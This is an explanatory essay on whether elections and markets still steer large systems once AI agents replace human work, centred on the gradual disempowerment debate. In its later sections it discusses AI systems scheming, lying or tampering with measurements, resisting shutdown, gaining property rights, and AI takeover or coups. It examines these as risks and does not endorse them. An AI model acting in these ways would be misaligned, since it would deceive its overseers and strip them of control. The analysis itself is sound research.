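# Whether voting and consumer choice still steer governments and markets when AI agents make most of the decisions

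## How elections and markets are supposed to correct large systems

A government or an economy is a large system, meaning that no single person controls its results. Millions of people live with those results, and when they dislike them, they can deliberately push back in two main ways, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Economists and political scientists have spent decades studying when these signals change anything. The question has come up again because companies and public offices have started handing decisions to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as buying goods or deciding cases, rather than only answering questions. AI agents do not yet make most decisions, so whether votes and purchases would still steer governments and markets if they did is a hypothetical question.

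Votes and purchases are the chief forms of explicit feedback, the deliberate signals people use to correct a system. A system can also serve people without such signals because it depends on their work, taxes, military service and cooperation. A king who never faces an election still wants his peasants fed if his army consists of peasants. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this dependence from explicit feedback and calls its result implicit alignment. Purchases fall near the border between explicit feedback and dependence. A shopper who drops a bad brand of coffee wants better coffee and probably isn't thinking about steering an industry, but producers can still learn something from the choice about what the shopper wants.

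Explicit feedback works as a loop with four steps. Say a city's buses start running late. Riders notice the delays. They work out who is responsible, perhaps a mayor who cut the transport budget. They send a signal by voting against the mayor or, if rival companies run the buses, by switching to a competitor. Then the service changes, because a new mayor restores the money or the company that lost riders hires more drivers. In practice, the change often comes before the signal. A mayor who expects angry riders at the next election may never cut the budget, so a loop that works well can produce few visible punishments.

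### Elections

*Democracy, Accountability, and Representation* (Manin, Przeworski and Stokes, 1999) compares two standard accounts of how voting makes governments serve voters. On the "mandate" view, parties offer programmes, voters pick one, and the winner carries it out. On the "accountability" view, voters judge governments by their results, and governments serve voters because they expect that judgment.

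A weakness of the mandate view is that nothing forces the winner to keep campaign promises. Sometimes breaking one is justified. A new government may find the treasury empty and have good reason to change course, but voters who can't see the books can't tell whether to believe it. The formal theory therefore mostly starts from accountability. In *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, Ferejohn (1986) assumes that voters ignore promises altogether and ask, like a Kansas farmer he quotes, "But what have you done for me lately?"

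This is the sanctioning model. The official wants things that voters don't want the official to have, and the threat of losing office holds the official back. In simplified form, an official serves voters if

d × W × (chance of re-election after good conduct − chance after bad conduct) ≥ R

W is the value to the official of another term in office, d is the factor that reduces that value because the next term lies in the future, and R is what the official gains now from bad conduct.

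Suppose a mayor values another term at 100 and d is 0.9. Her chance of re-election is 0.7 if she behaves well and 0.4 if she behaves badly, so the left side is 0.9 × 100 × 0.3, or 27. If steering a contract to a friend would bring her 20, she doesn't do it. But if responsibility becomes so tangled that voters can no longer tell who did what, and the difference between the two chances falls to 0.1, the left side drops to 9 and she steers the contract. This can happen even if everyone still votes and the count is honest. With these numbers, she steers the contract once the difference falls below about 0.22.

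The comparison goes back to *The Control of Politicians* (Barro, 1973). In Barro's model, an official can skim income from public spending and therefore wants more spending than the public does. Voters set a limit and re-elect the official only if spending stays under it. Because voters see everything and always remove an official who exceeds the limit, staying under it raises the chance of re-election from 0 to 1. The official therefore weighs only the money forgone this term against the discounted loss of the next term.

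Even then control is "only partially effective". If voters set the limit too tight, the official gives up on re-election and takes as much as possible before leaving, so voters have to let the official take something. Longer terms make this worse because the punishment comes later. A higher salary helps because the official then has more to lose. The threat of being voted out has no effect on an official in a final term. Ferejohn points out that if everyone knows which term is the last, voters won't elect anyone to it, which makes the term before it the last one, and so on back to the start. Barro suggests addressing the final-term problem through political parties, which outlast their politicians and can reward a good final term with a later appointment.

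Ferejohn adds that voters can't see what officials do, only how well they themselves are faring, which in his model is the official's effort multiplied by luck. Voters set a threshold and re-elect any official who meets it. The official learns the luck before deciding how much effort to make, then does just enough to meet the threshold if the luck is good enough, and otherwise does nothing and accepts defeat. In the simplest case, where every level of luck between zero and one is equally likely, the official meets even the best threshold only half the time. Gieczewski and Li, in *Incumbent Performance and Electoral Control: A Comment*, later found a mistake in the solution: voters do better with a threshold that starts high and loosens over time than with a constant one. Even then, the official makes an effort only to win the next term.

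Luck is a serious problem in real elections as well as in the model. When inflation or unemployment soars, voters cannot easily tell whether the cause is mismanagement or something outside the politician's control, a standard difficulty that *Political Accountability Under Moral Hazard* (2023) describes.

In Ferejohn's model, challengers matter because voters can replace the incumbent with them. They need not say or promise anything, and nobody would believe them if they did. How long a defeated party stays out of office also matters. With only two parties, the loser can expect to return fairly soon, so losing hurts less, and Ferejohn finds that voters get less out of the incumbent than they would with many parties competing.

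Ferejohn's bleakest result concerns divided voters. Suppose each voter demands a personal share of the benefits in return for support. The official needs only a majority and will serve the voters who ask for least. Anyone left out has a reason to ask for less, and the others then have to match, until the official owes nobody anything. Voters can avoid this by agreeing to judge the official by a common measure, such as how the whole economy is doing. Ferejohn notes that research on actual elections finds many people voting this way, though he doesn't model how they would come to agree on the measure.

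Some policies cost each voter too little to be worth investigating. Manin and colleagues give the example of American sugar subsidies, which cost each person $5.75 a year and brought the industry $1.5 billion. Finding out about the policy would cost a voter more than $5.75. The sixty-one senators who backed a sugar price subsidy had received an average of $13,473 each from the industry's political action committee, compared with $1,461 for the thirty-five who opposed it. The industry may have given to senators who already agreed with it, so the figures don't prove that money bought votes. Manin and colleagues also mention two limits on this kind of capture. If voters stay ignorant only about policies that cost them little, they can lose only a little from each one. Opposition parties also have an incentive to tell voters about these costs for free.

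The accounts so far treat politicians as interchangeable. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, Fearon (1999) distinguishes between using the vote to sanction poor performance and using it to select good types. Good types are politicians who are able, or who want what voters want, and so would govern well even with nobody watching. Fearon considers selection the better description of what elections do.

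Elections can also work by selection, where voters choose whoever is more likely to govern well rather than punish bad performance. Suppose half of all politicians are good types, who deliver a good term 80% of the time, while the rest do so 40% of the time. The probability that the incumbent is a good type rises from one half to two thirds after a good term and falls to one quarter after a bad one. For an unknown challenger it is still one half, so voters should keep an incumbent who had a good term and replace one who had a bad term. But if outside events matter so much that good types succeed 60% of the time and the others 55%, a good term raises the probability only to about 52%, and the election does little to separate good types from the rest.

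Selecting better politicians can conflict with sanctioning poor performance. A voter who suspects that the challenger would be better in office has a reason to switch even when the incumbent has met the voter's standard for reelection, and an incumbent who foresees this has less reason to try. If elections work mostly by sanctioning, voters need to be able to trace results to the incumbent's conduct every term. If they work mostly by selection, a government can serve people well even on matters voters never hear about, as long as the people they elected still make the decisions.

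Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita (2014), in *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?*, argue that voters can lose as well as gain when they learn more or reason better, because politicians change what they do in response.

### Markets

The economist William Hutt popularised the term "consumer sovereignty" in the 1930s for the idea that buyers, by choosing what to pay for, ultimately decide what producers make. If more people want oat milk, shops run out and reorder, the price rises, and the higher profit draws in new producers. If people lose interest, stock goes unsold, the price falls and some producers move to something else. No one has to coordinate these changes, and a farmer can respond to the price without knowing why tastes changed.

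Prices mostly affect how much producers make. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes two responses to a firm that lets its product get worse. Exit means leaving, usually for a competitor. Voice means staying and complaining, whether through a letter to the manager, a protest or a vote. Exit is simple and directly reduces revenue, but the firm may have to guess what went wrong. People who use voice explain what went wrong, but this takes effort, and a firm can ignore them if they have nowhere else to go.

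Exit discourages a firm from cutting quality only if enough buyers leave. Suppose a firm sells one unit to each of 1,200 buyers and earns 10 per unit, or 12,000 in total. Using worse materials would save 2 per unit, raising its earnings to 12 per unit at the same price. The firm would then make 13,200 if 100 buyers left, 12,000 if 200 left, and 10,800 if 300 left. The cut therefore raises total earnings unless at least 2/12 of buyers, or one in six, notice and leave.

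To correct a firm, buyers must both notice a problem and leave. If half the buyers notice but only a quarter of those can find an acceptable replacement, one in eight leaves and the firm comes out ahead. The buyers who stay may be just as annoyed as those who left, but the firm has no financial reason to care.

The threshold falls as the profit margin rises, because each lost buyer costs the firm more. A firm earning 30 per unit would break even on the same saving of 2 if one buyer in sixteen left, and would be worse off if any more did. This is the market version of Ferejohn's point that a more valuable office gives voters more leverage. But firms often earn high margins in markets where buyers have few alternatives.

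Markets also correct a narrower set of outcomes than elections can. A buyer notices when a shirt falls apart, but may never learn that the factory polluted a distant river, and would have no selfish reason to act on that knowledge. Boycotts and buying according to one's values are meant to close this gap, but they require people to choose what to buy for the sake of others, which is more demanding than ordinary shopping.

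### What both loops need

The two loops fail in similar ways. Each needs:

- information about the outcome, at a cost that makes it worth having (the sugar subsidy fails here);
- attribution, so that the signal lands on whoever caused the outcome and could have done otherwise;
- alternatives, whether a challenger ready to take office or another shop;
- weight behind the signal, which in an election means a vote that officials count and obey, and in a market means money;
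- a system able to carry out the change, which a government with an empty treasury may not be.

Elections and markets differ most in how much weight they give each person. Elections give every adult roughly equal weight, at least on paper. In a market, someone with ten times the budget can have ten times the influence, and someone with no money has none, however badly they need the product.

Dependence on people can make up for a weak feedback loop. In the earlier example, voters can no longer tell who did what, so the prospect of re-election is worth only 9 to the mayor as a reason to behave, while misconduct would gain her 20. Suppose misconduct would also drive away workers and taxpayers, and losing them would cost her 12. Her net gain from misconduct would then be 8, which is less than 9, so she behaves. An observer might well credit the election for the well-run city. But if the city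 stopped needing those workers and taxpayers, her gain would return to 20 and the same election would no longer restrain her.

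## The case that votes and purchases lose force when people are no longer needed

Some AI researchers expect whole governments and economies to stop needing people as workers and taxpayers. They argue that people will lose influence over these large systems step by step as AI takes their place, even if no AI ever seizes power. They call this gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues gave the fullest statement of it in a January 2025 paper. In July, they published a version as a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, titled *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had sketched a similar slow failure in 2019 in *What Failure Looks Like*. He worried that machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure, which isn't always what they want.

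Kulveit and colleagues make six claims:

1. Governments, economies and other large systems give people roughly what they want at present, but nothing guarantees that this will last.
2. People keep these systems in line both through explicit feedback and through the systems' dependence on them.
3. If AI takes over human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something that is bad for people, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
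5. Trouble in one system spreads to others. A company can use its wealth to change the law, and the new law can make it wealthier.
6. If enough systems drift away from what people want, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may struggle even to stay alive.

The claim that votes and purchases weaken too needs the most defence. Workers clearly lose leverage when nobody needs their work, since a strike achieves nothing if the employer can do without the strikers. It's much less obvious why a vote should lose force when people can still cast it and officials still count it.

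### Purchases without wages

A shopper can influence a coffee company only by spending money, and most people get their money by working. In the United States, the share of national income that pays for work (the labour share) has stayed around 60% for over a century. If AI does the work instead, wages fall, and so does people's spending unless they get income from elsewhere.

Economists often reply that automation has always created new jobs. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over only narrow tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person still had to know what to calculate, whereas AI can increasingly do both. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and co-author of the paper, defended the argument in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He accepts that, in principle, hiring a person will always be worthwhile at some wage,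 but he argues that employing people is a hassle. Firms don't want to hire twelve-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, and he expects them to come to see adults in much the same way.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) describe how AI could replace a large company's staff. Suppose an AI system does a junior employee's job for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. Most firms at first stop hiring juniors rather than fire anyone, and their lowest ranks empty as people are promoted or leave. Better systems then take over managers' work, and a recession gives the firm a reason to lay the managers off. Eventually only the top executives remain, and a few boards might replace them too, a step that Drago and Laine call their most speculative. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and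 AI assistants before they compete with AI agents directly. If so, the early losses may look like ordinary competition for jobs.

People who still have money may also make fewer decisions themselves. Firms would delegate investments, hiring and the choice of suppliers to AI, and shoppers would rely on its recommendations. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would be slower than its rivals and might go out of business. Duvenaud thinks people would come to see it as irresponsible to put a human in charge of surgery, or of most other important decisions.

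Drago and Laine argue that an economy that stopped serving ordinary shoppers would produce for whoever still had money and goals. Governments want to control territory, companies want to enrich their owners, and some very rich people might want to colonise Mars. The café chain would close, while landlords and energy companies would make more money than ever.

People could lose influence in this way while getting richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 and households buy 70 of it. It then grows to 1,000, and households, now living on dividends and government payments, buy 140. They buy twice as much as before, but their share of spending has fallen from 70% to 14%. Businesses will still want to sell them everyday goods such as coffee, so ordinary shoppers may notice nothing wrong. But households have lost influence over the general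 direction of the economy, such as how much land and electricity goes to data centres.

Absolute disempowerment is worse, because people can't reliably meet their basic needs even though the economy as a whole is rich. If growth makes land and energy three times as expensive, households with twice the money can afford less of both than before. Duvenaud expects this to come late, perhaps after a long, comfortable period, once the economy has doubled so many times that some basic resource runs short. He imagines a family living happily on an acre of land that could instead hold computers running millions of AI minds, and a government that starts to see the family as a waste of space. He points out that people already defend property taxes for pushing older owners out of houses bigger than they need.

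### Votes without leverage

Duvenaud thinks elections have always done less than people suppose, and that Western governments have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries mainly because they needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says. Even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and soldiers. He would be less afraid of an AI government that needed people than of a human one that didn't.

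Duvenaud supports this with a story from the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Prussia began educating ordinary people in the 1700s because armies with muskets had become more effective than knights and badly armed peasants, and those armies needed educated soldiers. The elites disliked the idea but had to accept it. Duvenaud suggests that the same process could run in reverse. It might not, since people often keep rights long after the original reason for granting them has gone, but they would have to defend those rights with less leverage than they had when they won them.

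Kulveit and colleagues describe three ties between a state and its citizens that AI could cut.

A government that depends on taxing its citizens' earnings has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and productive. If most of its revenue comes from AI companies instead, it starts to resemble a rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and taxes its citizens' work little. Drago and Laine suggest watching for this change in public accounts. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. The Intelligence Curse argues that even if parents always want human teachers for their children, a government that has no use for educated workers has less reason to pay those teachers.

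Security forces also tie a government to its people. If soldiers and police come from the same families as the people a government mistreats, they may refuse orders or let someone else overthrow it. Automated forces would remove that restraint, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grow. Duvenaud adds that human soldiers make coups difficult. If a stranger announces on the radio that he is now president, people can phone soldiers they know to check. If the army were made up of robots, anyone with the administrator's password could take power.

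The third tie is human discretion in law. Officials, judges and police officers interpret the rules they apply, and sometimes decline to apply one that would do obvious harm. If AI drafts, interprets and enforces the law, much of that discretion disappears. The law may also grow so complicated that people can't follow it or challenge it without help from AI.

A country could lose all three ties and still hold elections. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to keep making the formal decisions while relying on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Voters who disliked the results would struggle to work out what had gone wrong, and any inspectors they appointed would probably need AI to check the advice.

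Duvenaud thinks voters would also run into the limits of what any government can do. A candidate might win by promising that AI will never take anyone's job, then find no workable way to slow automation while other countries keep automating. Angry voters would pick someone tougher next time, and that person would fail for the same reason.

In the sanctioning model, opaque decisions weaken the threat of losing office, and independence from citizens makes misconduct more rewarding. If Duvenaud is right about competition between countries, selecting good politicians would fail too. Even a president who wants exactly what the voters want can't give it to them if every available policy would ruin the country. This part of his argument depends most on how fierce the competition turns out to be. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted that it would be fierce enough to force governments to take away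 people's political freedom, and Duvenaud conceded that leaders might see the danger and coordinate in time.

### When the state pays people's incomes

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, perhaps as a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), would only shift the problem of lost wages from the economy to politics. People would come to rely on the state for income at the same time as it stopped needing them.

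Once AI companies fund the mayor's city, she no longer has to worry about driving workers and taxpayers away. She can also now threaten to cut payments to anyone who makes trouble.

Kulveit and colleagues see the same pattern in other remedies. A government that protects its citizens from manipulative AI content gains power over what they see and hear. Giving citizens more direct control over the government would limit that power but also make the government more vulnerable to whatever had manipulated the citizens.

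Duvenaud expects a basic income to make politics nastier. If people can get richer only by persuading the government to pay their group more, one group's gain is another's loss, unless they can persuade it to pay everyone more. Many people would have little else to do and might become full-time activists. Governments would then restrict protest to keep order. Wiblin saw a tension, because the people who are supposed to be losing power would have more free time than ever and AI to help them organise. Duvenaud replied that this is why governments would crack down. He assumes the crackdown would succeed, so his argument depends heavily on automated police and soldiers.

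Voters who live on state payments can still have political influence, as pensioners do today when politicians court them. But governments still need pensioners' children to work and pay taxes, so the example doesn't show what happens when a government needs hardly anyone.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses this argument to urge governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so. Drago and Laine see an obstacle to such a tax, because a country that taxed its AI companies to fund a basic income could fall behind countries that didn't.

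### Why loyal AI and an off switch might not be enough

All of this could happen even with aligned AI, meaning AI that does what the people it works for want. Duvenaud's biggest reason for hope is that every citizen could have a loyal AI adviser that warns of trouble ahead, but he has two doubts. People can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate against it, as they did before the First World War. And a government might refuse to let citizens have AI that could organise an effective protest, which would leave them with advisers that are loyal only up to a point.

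In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a co-author says the central question is whether collective action gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. The co-author doesn't claim to know the answer, and nobody has yet had the chance to find out.

An off switch might seem to settle the matter. Suppose every AI system shuts down whenever its owner tells it to, and AI runs a large port. There are still many ways in which people could lose control of the port:

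- Three directors hold the switch, and nobody else has any say.
- The directors give it up, because they have come to believe that the AI deserves to go on existing, or because they fear that hackers or rivals on the board will use it.
- Parliament grants AI systems rights and bans arbitrary shutdowns.
- The city comes to depend on the port so completely that stopping it would cut off the food supply.
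- The directors keep the switch but never dare to use it, because a rival port that never stops would take their business.

The last case is a prisoner's dilemma. If all the ports stopped together, none would lose business to the others, but each port does best if it keeps going while the others stop. A slower danger is that some systems will have goals that happen to get in the way of a shutdown, though nobody designed them to resist one. Those systems will tend to stay running longest, and if developers build new systems from them, the tendency to obstruct shutdowns could grow.

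Most of these failures can be reversed for a while. Parliament can repeal a law, and port owners can sign an agreement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore treats disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost both their influence and every realistic way to regain it. By that standard, delegating decisions to an AI doesn't count as disempowerment as long as people can still change its goals or take back its authority.

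### Most people or everyone

Writers on this subject often don't distinguish between the claim that most people will lose influence and the claim that everyone will. Drago and Laine mainly argue that the "vast majority" of humanity will lose it, while Kulveit and colleagues argue that everyone will.

For most people to lose influence, AI has to replace most paid work, the income has to go mainly to those who own or control the AI, and elections have to fail to redirect that income. The result is power concentration, in which a few people gain control while most lose it. This can happen even if the AI works perfectly and stays completely loyal to its owners.

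Drago and Laine give a further reason to expect this. Talent is surprisingly hard to buy at present, because investors struggle to recognise brilliant engineers, there are few of them, and some care more about their work than about money. That gives talented people without wealth a way to gain power. But anyone who can pay for the computers can run copies of a brilliant AI engineer, so the rich would need far fewer people to cooperate with them, and outsiders would lose their main route to power.

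Everyone loses influence only if owners and rulers lose control too. This could happen if competition forces them to hand over one decision after another until they no longer understand what they own, or if AI systems gain the right to hold property and gradually outgrow them. AI also has to keep improving until it can run an economy without people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress.

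Duvenaud compares future owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who had land and political connections but missed out on most of the new wealth. He also mentions kings, who once held absolute power and became figureheads. These examples show that owners and rulers can lose their position without anyone planning it. But the wealth and power went to other people, namely industrialists and parliaments, so the examples are weak evidence that everyone could lose out at once.

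The claim that most people will lose control is easier to believe than the claim that humanity as a whole will, because fewer things have to go wrong. It is also enough to answer the question about votes and purchases. If a few hundred owners and officials keep full control of AI while everyone else's ballots and spending stop mattering, ordinary people have lost their means of correcting the system, even though humanity hasn't. Tom Davidson, a researcher who has written about AI-assisted coups, guesses in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the problems Kulveit and colleagues describe are a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

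Duvenaud is much gloomier. Rob Wiblin's summary of the interview puts Duvenaud's estimate of the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. That figure covers more than the slow route. Duvenaud thinks people will most likely lose some of their influence gradually and then lose the rest quickly, in a coup or an AI takeover that their weakened position has made easier.

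Soon after the paper appeared, readers complained that it gives few concrete scenarios. They wanted to know how shareholders would lose their purchasing power while companies still worked for them, and why no politician would win by pointing out that people were going hungry while the machines prospered. They asked for one simple story, even a caricature, in which every step was plausible and humans ended up with no power.

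Duvenaud has partly conceded the point. He told 80,000 Hours that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't go on collecting some small share of the wealth forever, and that any particular scenario so far in the future will sound far-fetched. In one scenario he sketched, a government installs an AI slightly more capable than any person, and factions fight over whether its instructions should put world peace or national interests first. The AI ends up with muddled goals and fails to arrange cooperation between countries. The factions keep editing it until it mostly serves the growth of one power structure, and everyone else is permanently marginalized.

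A follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, says that even thoughtful readers tend to avoid the core argument. Some may, but the question about shareholders addresses it directly, and Duvenaud's sketch doesn't answer that question. The sketch explains how most people could lose their say, but very rich humans may still run the resulting power structure.

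## The case that voters and owners stay in charge

Even if AI does all the work, somebody will own the companies it works for. Tom Davidson bases his reply to Kulveit and colleagues on this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes he wrote in 2025 after a couple of days with their paper. He agrees that human wages could disappear, but he doesn't think human income would disappear with them. He also finds it hard to see how people with plenty of money or high office would lose control of AI that does what they want.

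### Where the money goes

Suppose an economy produces 100, with 60 going to workers as wages and 40 to owners as profits, interest and rent. AI then takes over all the work, and output rises to 1,000. Wages fall to zero, but if AI systems own and earn nothing, the whole 1,000 goes to human owners, so humans as a group still receive all the income. Davidson complains that Kulveit and colleagues say little about why AI would come to own anything. He sees no competitive pressure for it to do so, because an owner can let AI run a business unsupervised and still keep the profits. Owners wouldn't need to be clever to stay rich, because their AI could invest for them, as venture capitalists invest other people's money today.

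AI systems might earn wages. Davidson expects those wages to be low, because anyone can run more copies of an AI by adding computers, and the copies would compete for work until they earned barely enough to pay for the computers. An AI that earns 10.20 an hour and pays 10 an hour for its computer has only 0.20 an hour left to save. If AI wages stayed high, governments could tax away more than half and give the money to people.

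One commenter objected that the argument about low wages would also imply that no company could ever grow, yet some companies earn more than their costs, reinvest the difference and outgrow their competitors. The commenter also expected AI income to be as hard to tax as corporate income, because an AI could blur the line between its own consumption and its business expenses. Davidson granted that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to running costs, but thought they might come close.

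The bigger problem for ordinary people is that the "human owners" could be very few. If ten people in a thousand own everything, the other 990 receive no income, even though all of it goes to humans. Davidson accepts this and expects economic power to become much more concentrated. He suggests one way to spread ownership that politicians wouldn't have to renew every year. The state would tax AI and give everyone money that they must by law invest, and they could spend only the return. Someone with a stake of 500,000 earning 4% would have 20,000 a year to spend.

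Kulveit replied that plans like this depend heavily on the state. Property rights last only as long as a state enforces them, though people in countries such as Britain and the United States tend to think of them as secure. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does today. Duvenaud answered that someone who loses their savings today can still go to work, but a pensioner who loses a pension may go hungry. Duvenaud's argument is stronger. The law that protects shareholders might not change, but a government that broke it would do far more damage once nobody had wages to fall back on.

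Duvenaud also noted that, in 2025, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good the advice they received. Another commenter replied that such laws would keep AI systems out too, and so would give AI no advantage over people. Davidson thought the laws would mainly help the humans who are allowed to invest, which again suggests power concentration.

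In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a co-author of the paper compares humans to monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have loyal human representatives, but these can't always make money as fast as humans who work for themselves, so they become a small and weak constituency. Companies and governments keep trying to buy the forest or tax it. Eventually even the monkeys with index funds have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent. Davidson rejects a similar comparison because no part of the human economy exists to supply monkeys, whereas an economy with human owners would supply humans. His argument holds as long as the owners decide what the economy produces and for whom.

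Voters and owners may not decide very freely what they want. Davidson expects people with money to control culture as well, because AI will produce whatever they choose to watch and read. Kulveit objects that culture shapes what people want. He believes, for example, that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no economic power influence Elon Musk's opinions. Davidson replies that humans would own the AI that produces culture, and that people will copy those who visibly flourish and avoid the habits of those who don't. Such copying might protect people from an addiction that ruins someone's life within a year, but it would work less well against a change in taste that affects everyone equally, because nobody would look worse off than their neighbours.

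### What people in office would see

Davidson's argument about governments depends on only a few people having to notice the danger. He counts two dominant countries, the United States and China, and a handful of leading AI companies, all controlled by perhaps dozens of people. If AI does what those people want, each can ask a truthful AI adviser whether the present course will cost them their power, and each would have strong selfish reasons to act on the answer.

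Davidson isn't troubled that politicians might leave nearly every decision to AI. He compares human decision-makers in such a world to ten-year-olds, and thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions over to AI that serves people's interests better than they can. In his view, people stay in control if the decisions are ones they would have wanted, whether a human or an AI makes them.

Rival leaders might still race each other into trouble. Davidson thinks they would probably face a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation can last. Suppose two governments each gain 3 a year while both keep humans in command of their armies, and 1 a year if both automate command. A government that automates alone gains 5 that year, after which its rival automates too. With d as the discount on next year's gains, as in the model of the mayor, keeping the agreement pays if

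3 / (1 − d) ≥ 5 + d / (1 − d)

which works out to d ≥ 0.5. Leaders who care about next year at least half as much as this year will hold back. But suppose the government that automates first can cripple its rival and go on gaining 5 every year. The right side becomes 5 / (1 − d), and no value of d makes the agreement worth keeping.

David Krueger, who also co-wrote the paper, describes something like the second case. He imagines two teams of humans and AI, where only the team with more power at the end of the week survives. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B tells its AI to do the same while keeping its humans in charge. Krueger predicts that Team A will survive, but its humans will no longer be in power.

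The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that only one team can survive. He argues that if each AI reliably does what its team wants, one team's AI can compete as hard as another's and still let the humans decide what to do with the winnings. Keeping people alive would cost little, since by his estimate feeding all of humanity would take around 1% of world output. When a commenter objected that food is a low bar, Greenblatt agreed that the typical person shouldn't find this reassuring.

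If the AI isn't yet reliable, B has to stop and fix it. Greenblatt supposes that B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, and that it spends one month on safety with an even chance of success. B then finishes first in a third of cases and keeps control in half of those, or one case in six. Without the delay or the safety problem, it would have won half the time. Greenblatt treats this as a loss that B suffers once, but Krueger expects the conflict between safety and performance to persist. A team that had to get through three separate contests at odds of one in six would succeed about once in 216 tries.

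Krueger also thinks leaders could see the danger clearly and accept it anyway. Someone might choose to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let AI take over afterwards. Each person who accepts such a bargain puts pressure on the rest. Even leaders who want to cooperate have to agree on how to split the gains, and there may be no obviously fair way to do it.

Good advice is also useless to people who won't take it. In a comment on Kulveit and colleagues, the researcher Steven Byrnes proposes a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom": an AI that follows people's preferences won't supply wisdom they lack. Hugo Chávez could have asked the world's best economists about price controls in Venezuela, and Byrnes sees little reason to think he would have listened to an AI any more than to them. Another commenter replied that people who ignore good advice lose influence only once, while those who listen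 keep theirs. If only one person in a hundred listened, the other ninety-nine would lose their influence, but human control over the future might shrink a hundredfold without vanishing.

### Voting to change course

So far the argument applies much more strongly to owners and officials than to voters, but Greenblatt extends it. He expects people to keep explicit control of almost every organisation, so shareholders in companies and citizens in democracies could vote to change course if things were heading for disaster. Neither group would knowingly choose an arrangement that strips it of power.

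Another commenter argues that if most voters care strongly about something, members of Congress have a reason to vote for it, and a large enough majority in Congress can usually pass a law even against the president's wishes. In the sanctioning model, a lawmaker who defies voters on such an issue is almost certain to lose the next election. With the mayor's numbers, the threat of losing would be worth up to 90, compared with 27 in an ordinary election. The argument is strongest for harms so plain that nearly everybody agrees about them. It is weaker for slow changes that voters can't trace to anyone, and the commenter concedes that a majority made up mostly of powerless people might fail.

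Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, names three conditions that he thinks would protect people:

- AI systems don't lie egregiously or tamper with measurements if their makers want to prevent it. A few might, as some companies do now, but a kind of AI police would keep such cases rare.
- No powerful society gives highly productive AI systems strong property rights until it is fairly confident that they share human values.
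- The world avoids any war that could destroy humanity or go on consuming its resources forever.

If all three conditions held, owners would know what their AI was doing and could redirect it. Politicians could replace a system that produced terrible results, even if nobody understood how it worked inside. Roger guesses there is a 20% chance that AI capable of replacing humans will scheme, meaning secretly work towards its own goals, and a 10% chance of serious lying even if it doesn't. Together, these guesses imply about a 28% chance that the first condition fails. He agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that once any condition fails, the feedback loops they describe would make it hard to restore.

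Raymond Douglas, who wrote the paper with Kulveit, thinks people could lose most of their influence without any of the three conditions fully failing. For example, manipulation rarely needs outright lies, and countries can compete recklessly because they fear a war that never comes. He considers AI rights the most important condition and expects it to fail first, since competition will push people to give AI real decision-making power regardless of its legal rights. Another commenter added that an AI that needed a bank account could find a willing human to open one.

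Douglas also says he has little idea what the companies he holds shares in are doing, and that many chief executives don't understand most of what goes on in theirs. Roger answers that companies still mostly serve their shareholders, which is why people are happy to buy shares. He is right about shareholders, but their job is unusually easy because they mostly want the same thing and can judge roughly from the share price and dividends whether they are getting it. Voters want many different things, and no single number measures whether they are getting them.

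### Whether power can become ceremonial

Kulveit doubts that formal power will keep anyone in control. The British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from customs collectors of around the thirteenth century. Early kings had a real say in what those collectors charged, and could spend the money. The present King has hardly any say in what is collected or how it is spent. Human owners might end up in a similar position, with AI collecting income in their names and largely ignoring what they want.

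Kulveit thinks a prime minister or chief executive already mostly serves the state or the company, in return for status and money. He expects institutions to align their AI with themselves, and he asks Davidson whom a government's AI would obey. If it served the state as a whole, he argues, officials would end up approving whatever it proposed. If it served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist.

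Davidson asks how AI could come to serve a state while bypassing the people who run it, and why those people wouldn't notice and change its goals. He also says an AI loyal to the state should pursue the state's formal aims, such as protecting its people. A third option is for the AI to take instructions from elected officials within the law, as civil servants do. Somebody would still have to decide what the AI does when the officials and the law conflict.

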